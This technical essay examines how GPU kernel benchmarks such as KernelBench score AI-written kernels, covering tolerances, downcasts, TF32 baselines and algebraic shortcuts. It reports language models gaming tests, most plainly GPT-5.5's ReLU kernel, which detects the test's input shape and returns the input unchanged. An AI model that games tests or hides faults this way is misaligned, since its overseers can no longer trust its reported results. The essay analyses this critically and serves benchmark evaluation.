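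A stricter tolerance can also reject legitimate fp32 kernels. *KernelBench-Verified* argues for a tolerance of 10⁻³ on fp32 tasks because a custom kernel adds numbers in a different order from PyTorch. It estimates the error in a million-term sum at 0.00012, which is above 10⁻⁴, and at up to 0.0006 after several such steps. The first figure is double the correct value because the paper gives the fp32 unit roundoff as 1.19 × 10⁻⁷, which is the machine epsilon. The unit roundoff is 2⁻²⁴, or 6.0 × 10⁻⁸. The corrected estimate is 0.00006, so one long sum would usually pass at 10⁻⁴, and the case for 10⁻³ depends on operations that chain several sums.

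Tightening the tolerance from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁴ lowered the share of level 1 tasks that GPT-5.5 solved from 99% to 83% and raised its mean speedup from 0.90× to 1.25×, even though the kernels were the same. The paper attributes the higher speedup to the stricter test removing tasks with long sums, such as layer normalization and softmax, on which the kernels were usually slower than PyTorch. However, a tolerance of 10⁻³ lets a kernel round its outputs to fp16.

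The table covers only the rounding of the output. Rounding the inputs to a multiplication can cause a much smaller error or a larger one, depending on the data. When a kernel multiplies two 4096 × 4096 matrices of random numbers between 0 and 1 in TF32, each output is around 1,000, and rounding the inputs shifts it by about 0.006, well within the allowance of about 0.1 at τ = 10⁻⁴. If the inputs are random numbers with an average of zero, positive and negative products cancel, and a typical output is around 40. The shift is then about 0.02 and the allowance only about 0.004, so the same kernel fails.

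### Iterative refinement

A program can use low-precision arithmetic and still solve a system of linear equations Ax = b accurately. It first finds a rough solution in low precision, which is fast. It then computes in 64-bit arithmetic how far Ax is from b, and reuses the low-precision work to correct the solution.

A single equation shows why this works. To solve 3x = 1, a program needs the reciprocal of 3, but suppose it can store only two digits of it, 0.33. The program computes the residual 1 − 3x with more digits, multiplies it by 0.33 and adds the result to x:

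| Round | x | Residual, 1 − 3x |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.33 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.3333 | 0.0001 |
| 2 | 0.333333 | 0.000001 |

Each round adds two correct digits, even though the reciprocal stays equally rough. The reciprocal affects how fast the error shrinks, and the accurate residual determines the final result.

For a full system of n equations, the steps are:

1. Factorize A into a lower triangular matrix L and an upper triangular matrix U in low precision, which takes about 2/3 n³ operations.
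2. Use L and U to find a first solution x.
3. Compute the residual r = b − Ax in 64-bit arithmetic with the original A.
4. Use L and U again to find a correction d that approximately solves Ad = r.
5. Add d to x and go back to step 3 until the residual is small enough.

Steps 3 and 4 take about 4n² operations. For 100,000 equations, the factorization takes about 17,000 times as many operations as one round of refinement, so nearly all the work runs at the speed of the low-precision format.

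Refinement does not work for every matrix. The condition number of A measures how much solving the system can magnify a small relative error. Each round multiplies the remaining error by roughly the condition number times the unit roundoff of the low-precision format, so for fp16 the condition number has to be well below 2,000. Above that, the corrections may stall or make the solution worse. *HPL-MxP Benchmark* (Dongarra and Luszczek, 2025) recommends GMRES as a more robust method for step 4. GMRES builds the correction from a series of matrix-vector products and uses L and U to speed up the search.

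HPL-MxP, formerly HPL-AI, is the low-precision counterpart of the TOP500 benchmark. In one scheme that Dongarra and Luszczek describe, a program handles the narrow strips at the edge of the matrix in 32-bit arithmetic. It updates the large remaining block, where most of the work is, with 16-bit multiplications and 32-bit totals. The measured time also includes the refinement and any scaling of the matrix.

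The final answer has to satisfy the same accuracy rule as in the 64-bit benchmark:

‖Ax − b‖ / ((‖A‖ ‖x‖ + ‖b‖) × n × ε) < 16

Here ‖·‖ measures the size of a matrix or vector and ε is 2⁻⁵³, the unit roundoff of 64-bit arithmetic. The rule does not refer to L and U, so a poor factorization leads to extra rounds of refinement or an invalid run, but never to a fast wrong answer that is accepted. The rule therefore makes the downcast legitimate for anyone who needs x to 64-bit accuracy.

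Dongarra and Luszczek report that the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, which has no GPUs, reached 10¹⁸ operations per second on HPL-MxP but only slightly over 0.4 × 10¹⁸ on the 64-bit benchmark. Machines with GPUs have reached nearly 10 × 10¹⁸ on HPL-MxP. The survey *Mixed-precision numerics in scientific applications* (2024) reports that the method was 4 times as fast as 64-bit factorization on a single V100 GPU for matrices whose diagonal entries outweigh the rest of their rows. These matrices are easy cases, and so is the HPL-MxP matrix, which the organizers generate so that elimination needs no row swaps.

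Few GPU kernels can use this method directly, because it works only when checking an answer takes far less work than computing it. Checking a softmax, for example, takes about as much work as computing it.

### The TF32 baseline

A speedup from low precision also depends on the baseline's format. PyTorch multiplies fp32 matrices on the ordinary cores by default, but a user can switch to TF32 with one line, `torch.set_float32_matmul_precision('high')`. A kernel that uses TF32 internally will look much faster than default PyTorch, but it is no faster than PyTorch with that line added.

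*KernelBench-Verified*, published in July 2026 by researchers at Meta and Stanford, measured how much this matters. Seven language models each wrote five kernels per KernelBench task, and the researchers kept the fastest correct one. They changed the standard evaluation by running the PyTorch baseline with TF32 switched on and requiring each kernel to also pass hidden tests with the inputs multiplied by 3, 0.01 or −1.

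GPT-5.5, the best model, had a mean speedup of 1.43× under the standard evaluation and 0.88× after both changes. (The mean is geometric, so a 2× speedup and a 2× slowdown average to 1×.) After both changes, none of the seven models averaged at least 1× at any level, although GPT-5.5 still beat the TF32 baseline on 53% of tasks.

At level 2, where most tasks combine a matrix multiplication or convolution with cheaper steps, the TF32 baseline lowered speedups more than the hidden tests did. The baseline alone lowered GPT-5.5's speedup from 1.67× to 0.88×, and the hidden tests then lowered it to 0.85×. At level 1, which has many operations that TF32 cannot speed up, the hidden tests lowered GPT-5.5's speedup from 1.37× to 1.17×, and the TF32 baseline then lowered it to 0.90×. Across the benchmark, the TF32 baseline at least halved the speedup of one or more models on 59 of the 250 tasks, 37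 of them at level 2.

The new baseline is also biased, because it penalizes kernels that use cuBLAS, NVIDIA's matrix library, for the multiplication, as the paper acknowledges. PyTorch's TF32 switch affects only PyTorch's own multiplications, so a kernel that calls cuBLAS directly uses fp32 unless it enables TF32 separately. Such a kernel can be slower than the baseline even though its arithmetic is more accurate. The TF32 baseline is right for a user who would accept TF32, and the paper considers its accuracy loss negligible for running neural networks. For a user who requires fp32 throughout, the baseline does a different task, and neither 1.43× nor 0.88× is the right speedup.

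To remove the mismatch, the researchers repeated the experiment with the reference and all inputs in bf16, told the models to optimize for that format, and raised the tolerance to 10⁻². PyTorch uses the matrix units for bf16 by default, so a kernel could no longer get faster by switching formats. GPT-5.5 reached 1.63× at level 2 and 1.12× at level 3, but only 0.90× at level 1. Several other models also passed 1× at level 2, including Gemini 3.1 Pro at 1.24×.

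The paper attributes the level 2 result to fusion, which runs several steps in one kernel so that intermediate results never go out to memory. The matrix units multiply twice as fast in bf16 as in TF32, so the steps that fusion can shorten take up a larger share of the runtime. On 21 level 2 tasks, kernels that were slower than the baseline in fp32 were faster than the baseline in bf16.

One of these tasks multiplies matrices and then applies four short steps. The kernel that fused the four steps ran at 0.21× the speed of the baseline in fp32 and at 1.70× in bf16. According to the paper, the multiplication takes about 0.8 ms in TF32 and 0.4 ms in bf16, and the other steps take about 0.15 ms in either. Removing those steps would therefore give a speedup of at most 1.19× in TF32 and 1.38× in bf16. The bf16 kernel exceeded that limit, so either something besides fusion contributed or the timings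 are too rough to set a reliable limit. The fp32 kernel must have taken about 4.5 ms, most likely because its multiplication ran in full fp32 on the ordinary cores.

The 1.63× mean also reflects a selection effect, because it covers only the tasks GPT-5.5 solved. It solved 84.5% of level 2 tasks in bf16, compared with 99% in fp32. Still, the input format cannot explain the gain, because the kernel and the baseline received the same bf16 data.

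### Stanford's 2025 kernels

In May 2025, Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models released kernels written by OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, some of them faster than PyTorch's own. The researchers ran both models on 10 level 1 tasks from KernelBench for five rounds. According to The Decoder's *AI-generated CUDA kernels outperform PyTorch in several GPU-heavy machine learning benchmarks*, the models wrote optimization ideas in ordinary language, then turned each idea into several versions of the code, and the fastest versions went on to the next round.

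4o4 AI's *Surprisingly fast AI-generated kernels we didn't mean to publish yet* followed KernelBench's rules. The reference ran in fp32, and lower-precision kernels counted as correct within a tolerance of 10⁻². The format table shows that both fp16 and bf16 outputs near 1 can pass at that tolerance.

One example of the downcast's effect is a kernel for two-dimensional convolution, which slides small filters over an image. PyTorch took 1.41 ms to run the convolution on an L40S GPU.

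| Round | Change | Time | Share of PyTorch's speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Basic kernel | 7.02 ms | 20.1% |
| 1 | Faster loading of constant data | 7.54 ms | 18.8% |
| 2 | fp16 multiplication on the matrix units | 3.46 ms | 41.0% |
| 5 | Index calculations saved and reused | 1.91 ms | 74.9% |
| 10 | The same for output addresses | 1.07 ms | 133.6% |
| 13 | Results written in pairs | 0.795 ms | 179.9% |

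Moving to fp16 on the matrix units in round 2 cut the time by more than half. Later rounds cut it by another factor of four, mostly through better handling of memory and indices. The final kernel was less than twice as fast as PyTorch, so without fp16 it might not have been faster at all.

Readers on the forum Hacker News objected to the comparison, in a thread that frontpage reproduces. One argued that a kernel with fp16 accuracy should be compared with an fp16 baseline and would probably lose to it. The Stanford researchers had acknowledged part of this problem in their post, writing that programmers optimize fp32 kernels less on recent hardware, which may make them easier to beat. Their own results against fp16 baselines support the objection. The Decoder reports that an fp16 matrix multiplication kernel reached 52% of PyTorch's speed, and a kernel for FlashAttention, a fast way to compute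 the attention step in language models, reached 9%.

Another reader ran the matrix multiplication kernel on two 4096 × 4096 matrices of random numbers between 0 and 1 and measured a mean squared error of about 0.056. The correct outputs are close to 1,024, and fp16 can represent only whole numbers just above 1,024 and only multiples of 0.5 just below it. Rounding the correct outputs to fp16 once at the end should therefore give a mean squared error of about 0.052, close to the measured one. The typical error is 0.02%, far inside the tolerance but hundreds of times larger than a good fp32 kernel would make. The reader thought it misleading to call such a kernel fp32.

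The criticism does not apply to all the kernels. A third reader found fp16 in only a couple of places in the code, such as the matrix multiplication, and the softmax kernel looked entirely standard. The fp16 kernels were correct under the contest rules. Their speedups were real for a user who accepts fp16 outputs and currently runs fp32, but that user could have gotten much of the speedup by using fp16 in PyTorch.

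### Should a benchmark ban downcasts?

KernelBench, from Ouyang and colleagues, later added a static check that reads a kernel's source code before the kernel runs and rejects explicit downcasts. The UK government's port has static checks on by default and lets a model whose kernel fails them try again up to ten times.

The main argument for a ban is that it makes speedups comparable. If one kernel computes in fp32 and another in fp16, their running times are weak evidence of which model writes better code. A tolerance cannot separate the two cases when the outputs are large or the inputs are all positive, as the TF32 example shows, but a rule about the source code can. The problem is also common. Undeclared downcasts were the most frequent exploit in *SOL-ExecBench*, where NVIDIA's researchers flagged 14.5% of submissions for some kind of reward hacking.

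A benchmark that bans lowering precision can still include low-precision tasks. *SOL-ExecBench* has 33 tasks taken from models that already use low-precision formats, 18 in FP8 and 15 in NVFP4.

The argument against banning lower precision is that users care about the result rather than the method. A strict check would reject a solver that factorized in fp16 and refined its answer to full accuracy, because the code would contain an explicit downcast. The check would also penalize a kernel that rounds data to fp16 in a step where the rounding cannot affect the stored output. Engineers use such tricks routinely, and a benchmark that forbids them may reward slower code.

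The check is also easy to miss, because the matrix units can round fp32 inputs to TF32 without any conversion in the kernel's code. Reading the source catches only the problems one looks for. In tests by Agarwal and colleagues, a static checker looked for calls to existing libraries and passed two softmax kernels that made no such calls but did almost none of the computation.

A ban on explicit downcasts is reasonable for a benchmark meant to measure skill at writing fp32 kernels, but it is a rough substitute for a precision plan. A plan could permit fp16 inputs with fp32 totals and forbid fp16 totals, but a search for conversions cannot distinguish the two. If the user accepts a smaller format, the benchmark can run the baseline in that format too. The UK port already lets the tester run its tasks in fp32, fp16 or bf16.

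## Algebraic reformulation

A programmer can also speed up a kernel without changing its number format by replacing its formula with an algebraically equivalent one that takes less work. The equivalence holds for real numbers, but in floating point even regrouping a sum can change the result.

Some reformulations keep every arithmetic step and change only where the data is stored or the order in which the kernel sums it. These can satisfy a precision plan. Others create new intermediate values, whose roundings the plan does not list. A tester has to judge these reformulations by an error bound that holds for every input the specification covers.

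### Fusing operations

By default, PyTorch runs each operation as a separate kernel that reads its inputs from the GPU's main memory and writes its result back. Operator fusion avoids most of this traffic by keeping the intermediate results on the chip. Dao, Fu and colleagues (*FlashAttention*, 2022) call fusion the most common way to speed up operations limited by memory access.

GELU, a smooth function that many neural networks apply to each number separately, is a good example. Its usual approximation is

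GELU(x) = 0.5x × (1 + tanh(0.79788 × (x + 0.044715x³)))

One KernelBench task computes this formula step by step, for which PyTorch launches seven kernels. In *KernelBench-Verified*, GPT-5.5 wrote a single kernel that loads four numbers at a time and does all seven steps before storing anything. Compared with PyTorch, it moved about a seventh as much data, ran 8.52 times as fast and needed about half the peak memory. Its largest error was below 10⁻⁵, even on the paper's hidden inputs. The kernel does the same fp32 arithmetic as the original, so it is an optimization even under a precision plan.

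The measured speedup still depends on the baseline. PyTorch's compiler, `torch.compile`, fuses many operations automatically, and PyTorch also offers GELU as a single built-in function. According to the Stanford team's post, one of its 2025 kernels, which fused a convolution with the two steps after it, ran 2.9 times as fast as default PyTorch but only 1.89 times as fast as compiled PyTorch. *KernelBench-Verified* used only the default mode as its baseline, partly because the compiler fails on some models.

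In bf16, fusion can also change the result. Separate kernels round every intermediate result to bf16 when they store it, while a fused kernel can keep it in fp32. The fused kernel is then more accurate but no longer matches the separate kernels. Liger-Kernel's developers faced this conflict between accuracy and parity with GEGLU.

Another safe reformulation appeared in Stanford's convolution kernel. Each output of a convolution is a sum of products between a filter and a patch of the image. Multiplying a matrix whose rows are the filters by a matrix whose columns are the patches therefore gives all the outputs, and the matrix units can do this multiplication. Stanford's kernel multiplied a 96 × 363 matrix of filters by 302,500 patches without storing the matrix of patches. Each output was still a sum of the same 363 products. The same round of changes converted the data to fp16, which caused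 the loss of accuracy.

### FlashAttention

FlashAttention is a well-known fast kernel that computes attention exactly. In attention, each of N tokens (pieces of text) has three vectors of d numbers, which form the rows of the matrices Q, K and V. The output is softmax(QKᵀ)V, with softmax applied to each row. Standard code writes the N × N matrix QKᵀ to main memory and reads it back for the softmax, then writes the softmax output to main memory and reads it back to multiply it by V. With N = 1,024 and d = 64, QKᵀ has 16 times as many entries as Q.

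FlashAttention works on blocks small enough to stay in the GPU's fast on-chip memory. The difficulty is that softmax divides by a sum over the whole row, which the kernel does not know until it has seen every block. For each row, the kernel therefore keeps the largest score so far, m, and the running sum ℓ of exp(score − m). It combines two blocks as follows:

m = max(m₁, m₂) and ℓ = exp(m₁ − m) × ℓ₁ + exp(m₂ − m) × ℓ₂

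Suppose the exponentials of the four scores in a row are 1, 2, 4 and 1, and each block holds two of them. The first block gives exp(m₁) = 2 and ℓ₁ = 1.5, and the second gives exp(m₂) = 4 and ℓ₂ = 1.25. The combined sum is 0.5 × 1.5 + 1.25 = 2, which equals (1 + 2 + 4 + 1) / 4. The kernel rescales its partial outputs in the same way.

Dao and colleagues prove that the method returns softmax(QKᵀ)V. They also timed it on an A100 with the language model GPT-2 medium, including the backward pass that training needs:

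| | Standard attention | FlashAttention |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (billions of operations) | 66.6 | 75.2 |
| Main memory traffic | 40.3 GB | 4.4 GB |
| Time | 41.7 ms | 7.3 ms |

FlashAttention does 13% more arithmetic than standard attention because it recomputes parts of the attention matrix instead of storing them, but it takes less than a fifth of the time. A survey of attention methods, *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), gives a more typical speedup of 2 to 3 times over PyTorch's standard attention.

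"Exact" refers to real arithmetic. The rescaling steps add a few roundings, so the last bits differ from those of standard attention. Shi wrote a separate reference program for attention that follows FlashAttention's steps. In fp32, the extra errors are tiny compared with any tolerance a user is likely to set, so FlashAttention is an optimization.

### One-pass variance

Normalization kernels need the variance of each group of numbers, which is the average squared distance from the mean. The usual method reads the data twice, first to find the mean and then to add up the squared distances. The variance also equals E[X²] − E[X]², the average of the squares minus the square of the average. With this formula, a kernel can read the data once, keep running totals of the values and their squares, and subtract at the end.

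Take the numbers 10000, 10001 and 10002. The two-pass method finds the mean, 10001, and the squared distances 1, 0 and 1, so the variance is 2/3. The one-pass method has to store numbers around 100 million, where fp32 can represent only multiples of 8:

| Quantity | Exact value | fp32 value |
|---|---|---|
| 10000² | 100,000,000 | 100,000,000 |
| 10001² | 100,020,001 | 100,020,000 |
| 10002² | 100,040,004 | 100,040,000 |
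| Average of the squares | 100,020,001.67 | 100,020,000 |
| Square of the average | 100,020,001 | 100,020,000 |
| Variance | 0.67 | 0 |

This loss of accuracy when a program subtracts nearly equal numbers is called cancellation. The result can be worse than 0, because GPU compilers often merge a multiplication and a subtraction into one step with a single rounding. The kernel then computes 100,020,000 − 100,020,001 = −1, and the square root of this negative variance is NaN ("not a number").

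The one-pass formula loses more accuracy when the mean is large relative to the spread. Shi stress-tests normalization kernels on rows of numbers around 1,000 with a standard deviation of 1. On such a row, a single fp32 rounding of E[X²] can change the variance by 3%. When the mean is close to zero, the formula is about as accurate as the two-pass method.

A kernel can also avoid the problem in a single pass. Welford's algorithm keeps a running mean and a running total of squared distances from the mean. For the n-th number x, it computes d = x − (old mean), moves the mean by d/n and adds d × (x − new mean) to the total. For the three numbers above, the total goes from 0 to 0.5 to 2, and dividing by 3 gives the correct variance of 2/3.

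GPT-5.5 computed variance as E[X²] − E[X]² in a kernel for a KernelBench task that ends with GroupNorm. GroupNorm subtracts each group's mean and divides by the square root of its variance. On the standard inputs, between 0 and 1, the error was below 10⁻⁴. The largest error was 0.236 when *KernelBench-Verified* multiplied the inputs by 3, and 0.089 when it multiplied them by 0.01. These errors are serious because GroupNorm outputs are typically around 1.

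The paper attributes both failures to the variance formula, but this explanation does not fit the tripled inputs well. Tripling a set of numbers multiplies E[X²], E[X]² and the variance by 9, so the relative error should stay about the same. The kernel also applies a nonlinear function and adds a bias before normalizing, which could change the ratio of mean to spread. But to produce an fp32 error of 0.236, the mean would have to be at least about a hundred times the spread, which is unlikely with random inputs. The kernel may therefore have another bug. The fused bf16 kernel that ran at 1.70 times the speed of its baseline uses the same variance formula with fp32 totals and passed the same hidden tests.

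PyTorch's GroupNorm accepts data with any mean, so replacing its variance calculation with the one-pass formula is a substitution. The change would be an optimization if the specification limited inputs to data with a mean near zero.

### Softmax without the maximum

Softmax divides the exponential of each score by the sum of the exponentials in its row. Most implementations first subtract the row's largest score from every score. Over the real numbers, this doesn't change the result, because the same factor cancels from the numerator and denominator. A kernel that skips the subtraction doesn't need to find the maximum.

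But e⁸⁹ is too large to represent in fp32. For the scores 100 and 99, the simple formula divides infinity by infinity and returns NaN instead of 0.73 and 0.27. If every score is below about −104, all the exponentials round to 0 and the kernel divides 0 by 0. In fp16, overflow starts at a score of about 11.1.

A softmax kernel that skips subtracting the maximum score easily passes tests on random scores between 0 and 1, but it does a different task unless the specification limits the scores. Skipping the subtraction also saves less than it seems to, because FlashAttention's running maximum lets a kernel do it in a single pass.

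### Fast matrix multiplication

Strassen's method saves multiplications by adding and subtracting matrix entries before it multiplies them. For two 2 × 2 matrices A and B, the ordinary method computes the top right entry of the product as a₁₁b₁₂ + a₁₂b₂₂. Strassen's method adds two of its seven products:

a₁₁(b₁₂ − b₂₂) + (a₁₁ + a₁₂)b₂₂

In the expanded expression, a₁₁b₂₂ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels, but its rounding error remains. This matters when a₁₁b₂₂ is much larger than the answer. If a₁₁ and b₂₂ are 10,000 and a₁₂ and b₁₂ are 0.0001, the correct entry is 2, and the ordinary method gets it right up to a tiny rounding error. In fp32, b₁₂ − b₂₂ rounds to −10,000 and a₁₁ + a₁₂ rounds to 10,000, so the two products are −10⁸ and 10⁸, and Strassen's method returns 0.

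Whether this counts as stable depends on what the error is compared with. *Guaranteed DGEMM Accuracy While Using Reduced Precision Tensor Cores* (2025), a paper on 64-bit matrix multiplication, uses the strict standard:

|computed entry − exact entry| ≤ f(n) × ε × (the same entry of |A||B|)

Here |A| is A with every entry replaced by its absolute value, ε is the precision of the format, and f(n) describes how the error grows with the size of the matrices. For a program to earn a "grade A", f(n) must grow no faster than n. In the example, the entry of |A||B| is 2, so an error of 2 is far too large. The paper cites a proof by Miller that this strong stability requires on the order of n³ operations, which rules out Strassen's method. In the paper's experiments on random matrices, the error of a simple Strassen program grew faster than grade A allows.

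The looser standard compares the error with the largest entry of A times the largest entry of B. In the example that product is 10⁸, so an error of 2 is a relative error of 2 × 10⁻⁸, which is below the fp32 unit roundoff. *Fast matrix multiplication is stable* (Demmel, Dumitriu and colleagues, 2006) shows that a large class of fast methods is stable under this kind of standard. Strassen's method is therefore an optimization for a user who needs errors that are small relative to the largest entries, but a substitution for one who needs every small entry to be accurate. A test like KernelBench's, which checks each element, would reject the 0 in the example.

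*A Framework for Practical Parallel Fast Matrix Multiplication* (2014) described numerical stability as an obstacle to the wide use of fast methods. AI systems have since found new fast methods. Each is an exact identity that a computer can verify by expanding the products, but verifying it does not show how large the rounding error will be.

AlphaTensor, a reinforcement-learning system from Google DeepMind, searched for matrix multiplication methods that use few scalar multiplications. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), its developers also rewarded measured speed on a V100 GPU and on one of Google's TPU chips. It found methods that may need as many multiplications as Strassen's but ran significantly faster because their order of operations suited the hardware better. The reward did not include rounding error.

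Matrix multiplication methods that use the same number of multiplications can differ a lot in accuracy. *Improving the numerical stability of fast matrix multiplication* (2015) reports 479 methods for one small matrix shape. All of them use 20 multiplications, but they have 208 different combinations of speed and stability measures. A search that rewards only speed may therefore pick an inaccurate method when an equally fast, more accurate one exists.

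More is known about the method from AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind agent that uses language models to write and improve programs. In 2025 it found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than two rounds of Strassen's method. *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices* (Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic, 2026) compares versions of this method that avoid complex numbers. The table uses these results to show how much the bound on the largest error grows when n quadruples. The row for the ordinary method comes from the classical bound for a sum of n products.

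| Method | Multiplications for 4 × 4 | Bound based on the inputs' largest entries | Bound based on the inputs' root sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 64 | ×16 | ×4 |
| Winograd's variant of Strassen | 49 | ×324 | ×64 |
| Strassen | 49 | ×144 | ×47 |
| First 48-multiplication version without complex numbers | 48 | ×288 | ×38 |
| More accurate 48-multiplication version | 48 | ×148 | ×25 |

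The two columns measure the inputs differently, so their numbers are comparable only within a column. Strassen's method has the best bound of the fast methods by the first measure, but both 48-multiplication versions have better bounds by the second. In experiments on normally distributed random matrices, the errors followed the order of the second column. The two 48-multiplication versions differ only by a change of basis, which shows how much accuracy can vary between forms of the same method. The more accurate version needs about 20% more operations, although a further change of basis removes the extra operations with similar accuracy. Using 48 multiplications instead of 49 saves only 2% of them in each round.

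These bounds apply to Dumas and colleagues' versions, so they do not establish the accuracy of AlphaEvolve's original complex-number method. All the fast methods in the table have weaker bounds than the ordinary method.

### When the answer is always zero

Some simplifications are valid but leave nothing to measure. *KernelBench-Verified* found three level 2 tasks in KernelBench whose output is zero for every input:

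- Task 23 applies a convolution, then GroupNorm, then takes the mean. GroupNorm has already subtracted each group's mean, so the result is zero.
- Task 80 reduces each row to its largest value, then subtracts the mean of that single value, which leaves zero. GELU then turns zero into zero.
- Task 83 replaces every positive number with 0, then every negative number with 0.

GPT-5.5 recognized all three and returned zeros, which gave speedups of 71×, 34× and 235×. The kernels ran in about 0.01 to 0.02 ms, while the PyTorch versions took 0.39 to 4.27 ms.

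The paper was right to exclude tasks 80 and 83, even though returning zeros is a perfect optimization of the specification and a good compiler might do the same. People use KernelBench scores to judge how well a model writes kernels, and a kernel that fills memory with zeros gives little evidence of that. TOP500 similarly bans Strassen's method to keep its score measuring what it is supposed to measure. Including the three tasks would have raised GPT-5.5's mean speedup at level 2 from 0.85× to about 0.98×.

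The paper kept three other tasks on which valid simplifications gave speedups of more than 10×. In one, a convolution followed by two averages reduces to the product of the filter's sum, the input's sum and a constant. The answer still depends on the input, so the kernel has to do some computation.

KernelBench's developers had already removed some tasks like these. Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab reports that METR had filtered out 43 tasks, some because their output was constant. One example is the mean of a softmax, which is always 1 divided by the number of entries. The lab repaired most faulty tasks and replaced those it could not fix. It kept some tasks with drastic reductions or redundant steps when they matched real use, as in classification.

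### Identities with a hidden condition

The identity in task 23 depends on a condition that the paper does not mention. By default, PyTorch's GroupNorm also multiplies each channel by a learned scale and adds a learned shift. The mean is zero when these have their initial values of 1 and 0, but usually not after training changes them. A kernel that returns zeros is therefore usually wrong for a trained layer. The paper's check with different random inputs would not reveal this, because the scale and shift always start at the same values.

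A kernel from Gemini 3 Flash relied on a similar condition in NetVLAD, a network layer that summarizes a set of features as K = 32 cluster vectors of 512 numbers each. The layer scales each vector to length 1, joins them into one long vector, and scales that to length 1 as well. If all K vectors have length 1, the long vector has length √K, so the kernel skipped the second length calculation and multiplied the long vector by 1/√K.

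The shortcut fails when a cluster is empty, because a vector of zeros cannot be scaled to length 1. With one empty cluster out of 32, the correct factor is 1/√31, and the kernel's outputs are 1.6% too small. With 16 empty clusters, they are 29% too small. Random test inputs never produced an empty cluster, so the kernel passed, though it was only about 10% faster. A test with one empty cluster might also have missed the error, because the output's 16,384 entries are typically around 0.008, and 1.6% of that is far below the tolerance of 0.001.

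As written, the kernel is a substitution, because NetVLAD's specification allows empty clusters. It would become an optimization with a small change: adding up the squares of the scaled cluster lengths and using that total in place of K. The kernel already computes each cluster's length, so it wouldn't need to read the long vector again.

*KernelBench-Verified* found this shortcut in an audit that used two language models as judges, and it investigated only the kernels that both flagged. Only one judge flagged another eight kernels, which compute transposed convolutions, operations that spread each input value over several outputs. The paper describes the algebraic simplifications in these kernels as incorrect but within tolerance on the hidden inputs, but does not count them as confirmed reward hacking.

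## Skipped work and approximate algorithms

A kernel can also run faster by skipping part of the work. This is safe when the skipped part is guaranteed not to affect the result. Without that guarantee, the kernel returns an approximation, and someone has to decide how much error is acceptable.

### Work the task makes unnecessary

An upper triangular matrix has only zeros below its diagonal, and the product of two such matrices is also upper triangular. For the KernelBench task that multiplies them, PyTorch computes the full product and then sets everything below the diagonal to zero. Agarwal and colleagues found that GPT-5.6's kernel, one of its verified speedups, wrote only 50.01% of the output. This is the right amount because an n × n matrix has n(n + 1)/2 entries on or above the diagonal, which is 50.01% of the total for n = 4,096.

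Skipping that half is correct for any input, because PyTorch would have zeroed it anyway. A kernel can also skip products inside each sum. The entry in row i and column j needs only the products from position i to position j, since all the others include a zero. With both skips, the kernel does about n³/6 multiplications instead of n³. The second skip is correct only if the inputs are triangular, which the task specifies.

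### Returning the input as the answer

ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves the rest unchanged. KernelBench tests it on a 4,096 × 393,216 matrix of random numbers between 0 and 1, so the correct output equals the input. GPT-5.5, whose prompt included the code that generates the test inputs, wrote a kernel that checks whether the input has those dimensions. If it does, the kernel returns the input without computing anything. Otherwise, it runs a correct ReLU.

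*KernelBench-Verified* reports a speedup of 374×, the highest in its experiments. When the researchers negated the inputs, the largest error was 1.0.

A quick estimate shows the 374x speedup could not be real. Reading 1.6 billion fp32 numbers and writing as many back moves 12.9 GB, which takes at least 2.7 ms at the H200's memory bandwidth of 4.8 TB per second. A kernel that wrote its output could be 374 times as fast as PyTorch only if PyTorch took at least a second.

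The paper calls this deliberate reward hacking. Code alone cannot prove intent, but the check on the dimensions is hard to explain any other way. The size of a matrix doesn't determine the signs of its entries, so the check doesn't make the shortcut safe. It only detects the test, as NVIDIA's drivers detected 3DMark03. A tester who tried other shapes would trigger the correct fallback and see nothing wrong.

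The same shortcut would be legitimate if the inputs could never be negative. For example, a compiler can remove a ReLU that directly follows another ReLU.

### Stopping a product at zero

Another GPT-5.5 kernel, which computes a cumulative product, is harder to judge. A cumulative product replaces each number in a row with the product of all the numbers up to and including it. KernelBench's task uses a 32,768 × 32,768 matrix of random numbers between 0 and 1. The products shrink by a factor of about e (2.718) per step on average, so after about 100 steps the product in a typical row falls below the smallest positive fp32 number and becomes 0.

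The kernel fills the output with zeros, multiplies along each row and stops when the product equals 0. It ran 4.3 times as fast as PyTorch. Both judges flagged it in the audit that also caught the NetVLAD shortcut, and the paper counts it as a genuine hack.

One judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, incorrectly reported that later outputs would stay at 0 in rows whose product never reaches 0. The kernel stops only when the product is exactly 0, so it processes those rows to the end. Once the product is 0, multiplying it by any finite number gives 0 again, so for finite inputs the kernel returns the same values as the same loop without the early stop.

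The other judge, GPT-5.5, flagged that inputs can also contain infinity or NaN, and that multiplying 0 by either gives NaN. If a NaN appears after the product has reached 0, PyTorch returns NaN for the rest of the row, while the kernel returns 0.

There are good arguments for accepting the kernel anyway. Libraries for sparse matrices, which are mostly zeros, routinely skip multiplications by zero and so have the same exception. The audit also treats this kernel inconsistently. GPT-5.5 was the only auditor to flag 34 other kernels, mostly for how they handle NaN and other edge cases, and the paper calls those differences arguable and does not count them as hacks. The cumulative product would have been in that group without Claude's mistaken objection.

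However, engineers rely on NaN as a sign that a computation has gone wrong, and a kernel that turns it into 0 hides the fault. C compilers can also assume that no NaN or infinity will occur, but only if the programmer asks for it. The kernel could check each row for NaN, but then it would have to read the whole input, which the early stop avoids. The early stop is an optimization if the specification promises finite inputs. As a replacement for PyTorch's function, it is a substitution that affects only unusual inputs.

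The kernel is also fast on fewer inputs than it handles correctly. The paper says that the product reaches 0 within about 150 numbers on all four of its input sets, which cannot be right for the inputs multiplied by 3. The logarithm of a random number between 0 and 3 averages about +0.1, so those products grow and overflow after about 900 steps. The researchers dropped that input set for this task because the reference returned NaN or infinity. The kernel would probably have handled growing products correctly but slowly, since one thread per row would have to do all 32,768 multiplications in order.

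A milder case involves an LSTM, a network that processes a sequence step by step and carries a state from one step to the next. When the caller supplies no starting states, the reference uses random ones, but Claude Sonnet 4.6's kernel used zeros. The starting state hardly mattered after 512 steps, so the outputs agreed within 0.001. The kernel was only 1.02 times as fast as the baseline. It still does a different task, and the outputs could differ substantially on a short sequence or in a trained network that retains information from its early states.

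### Shapes and values

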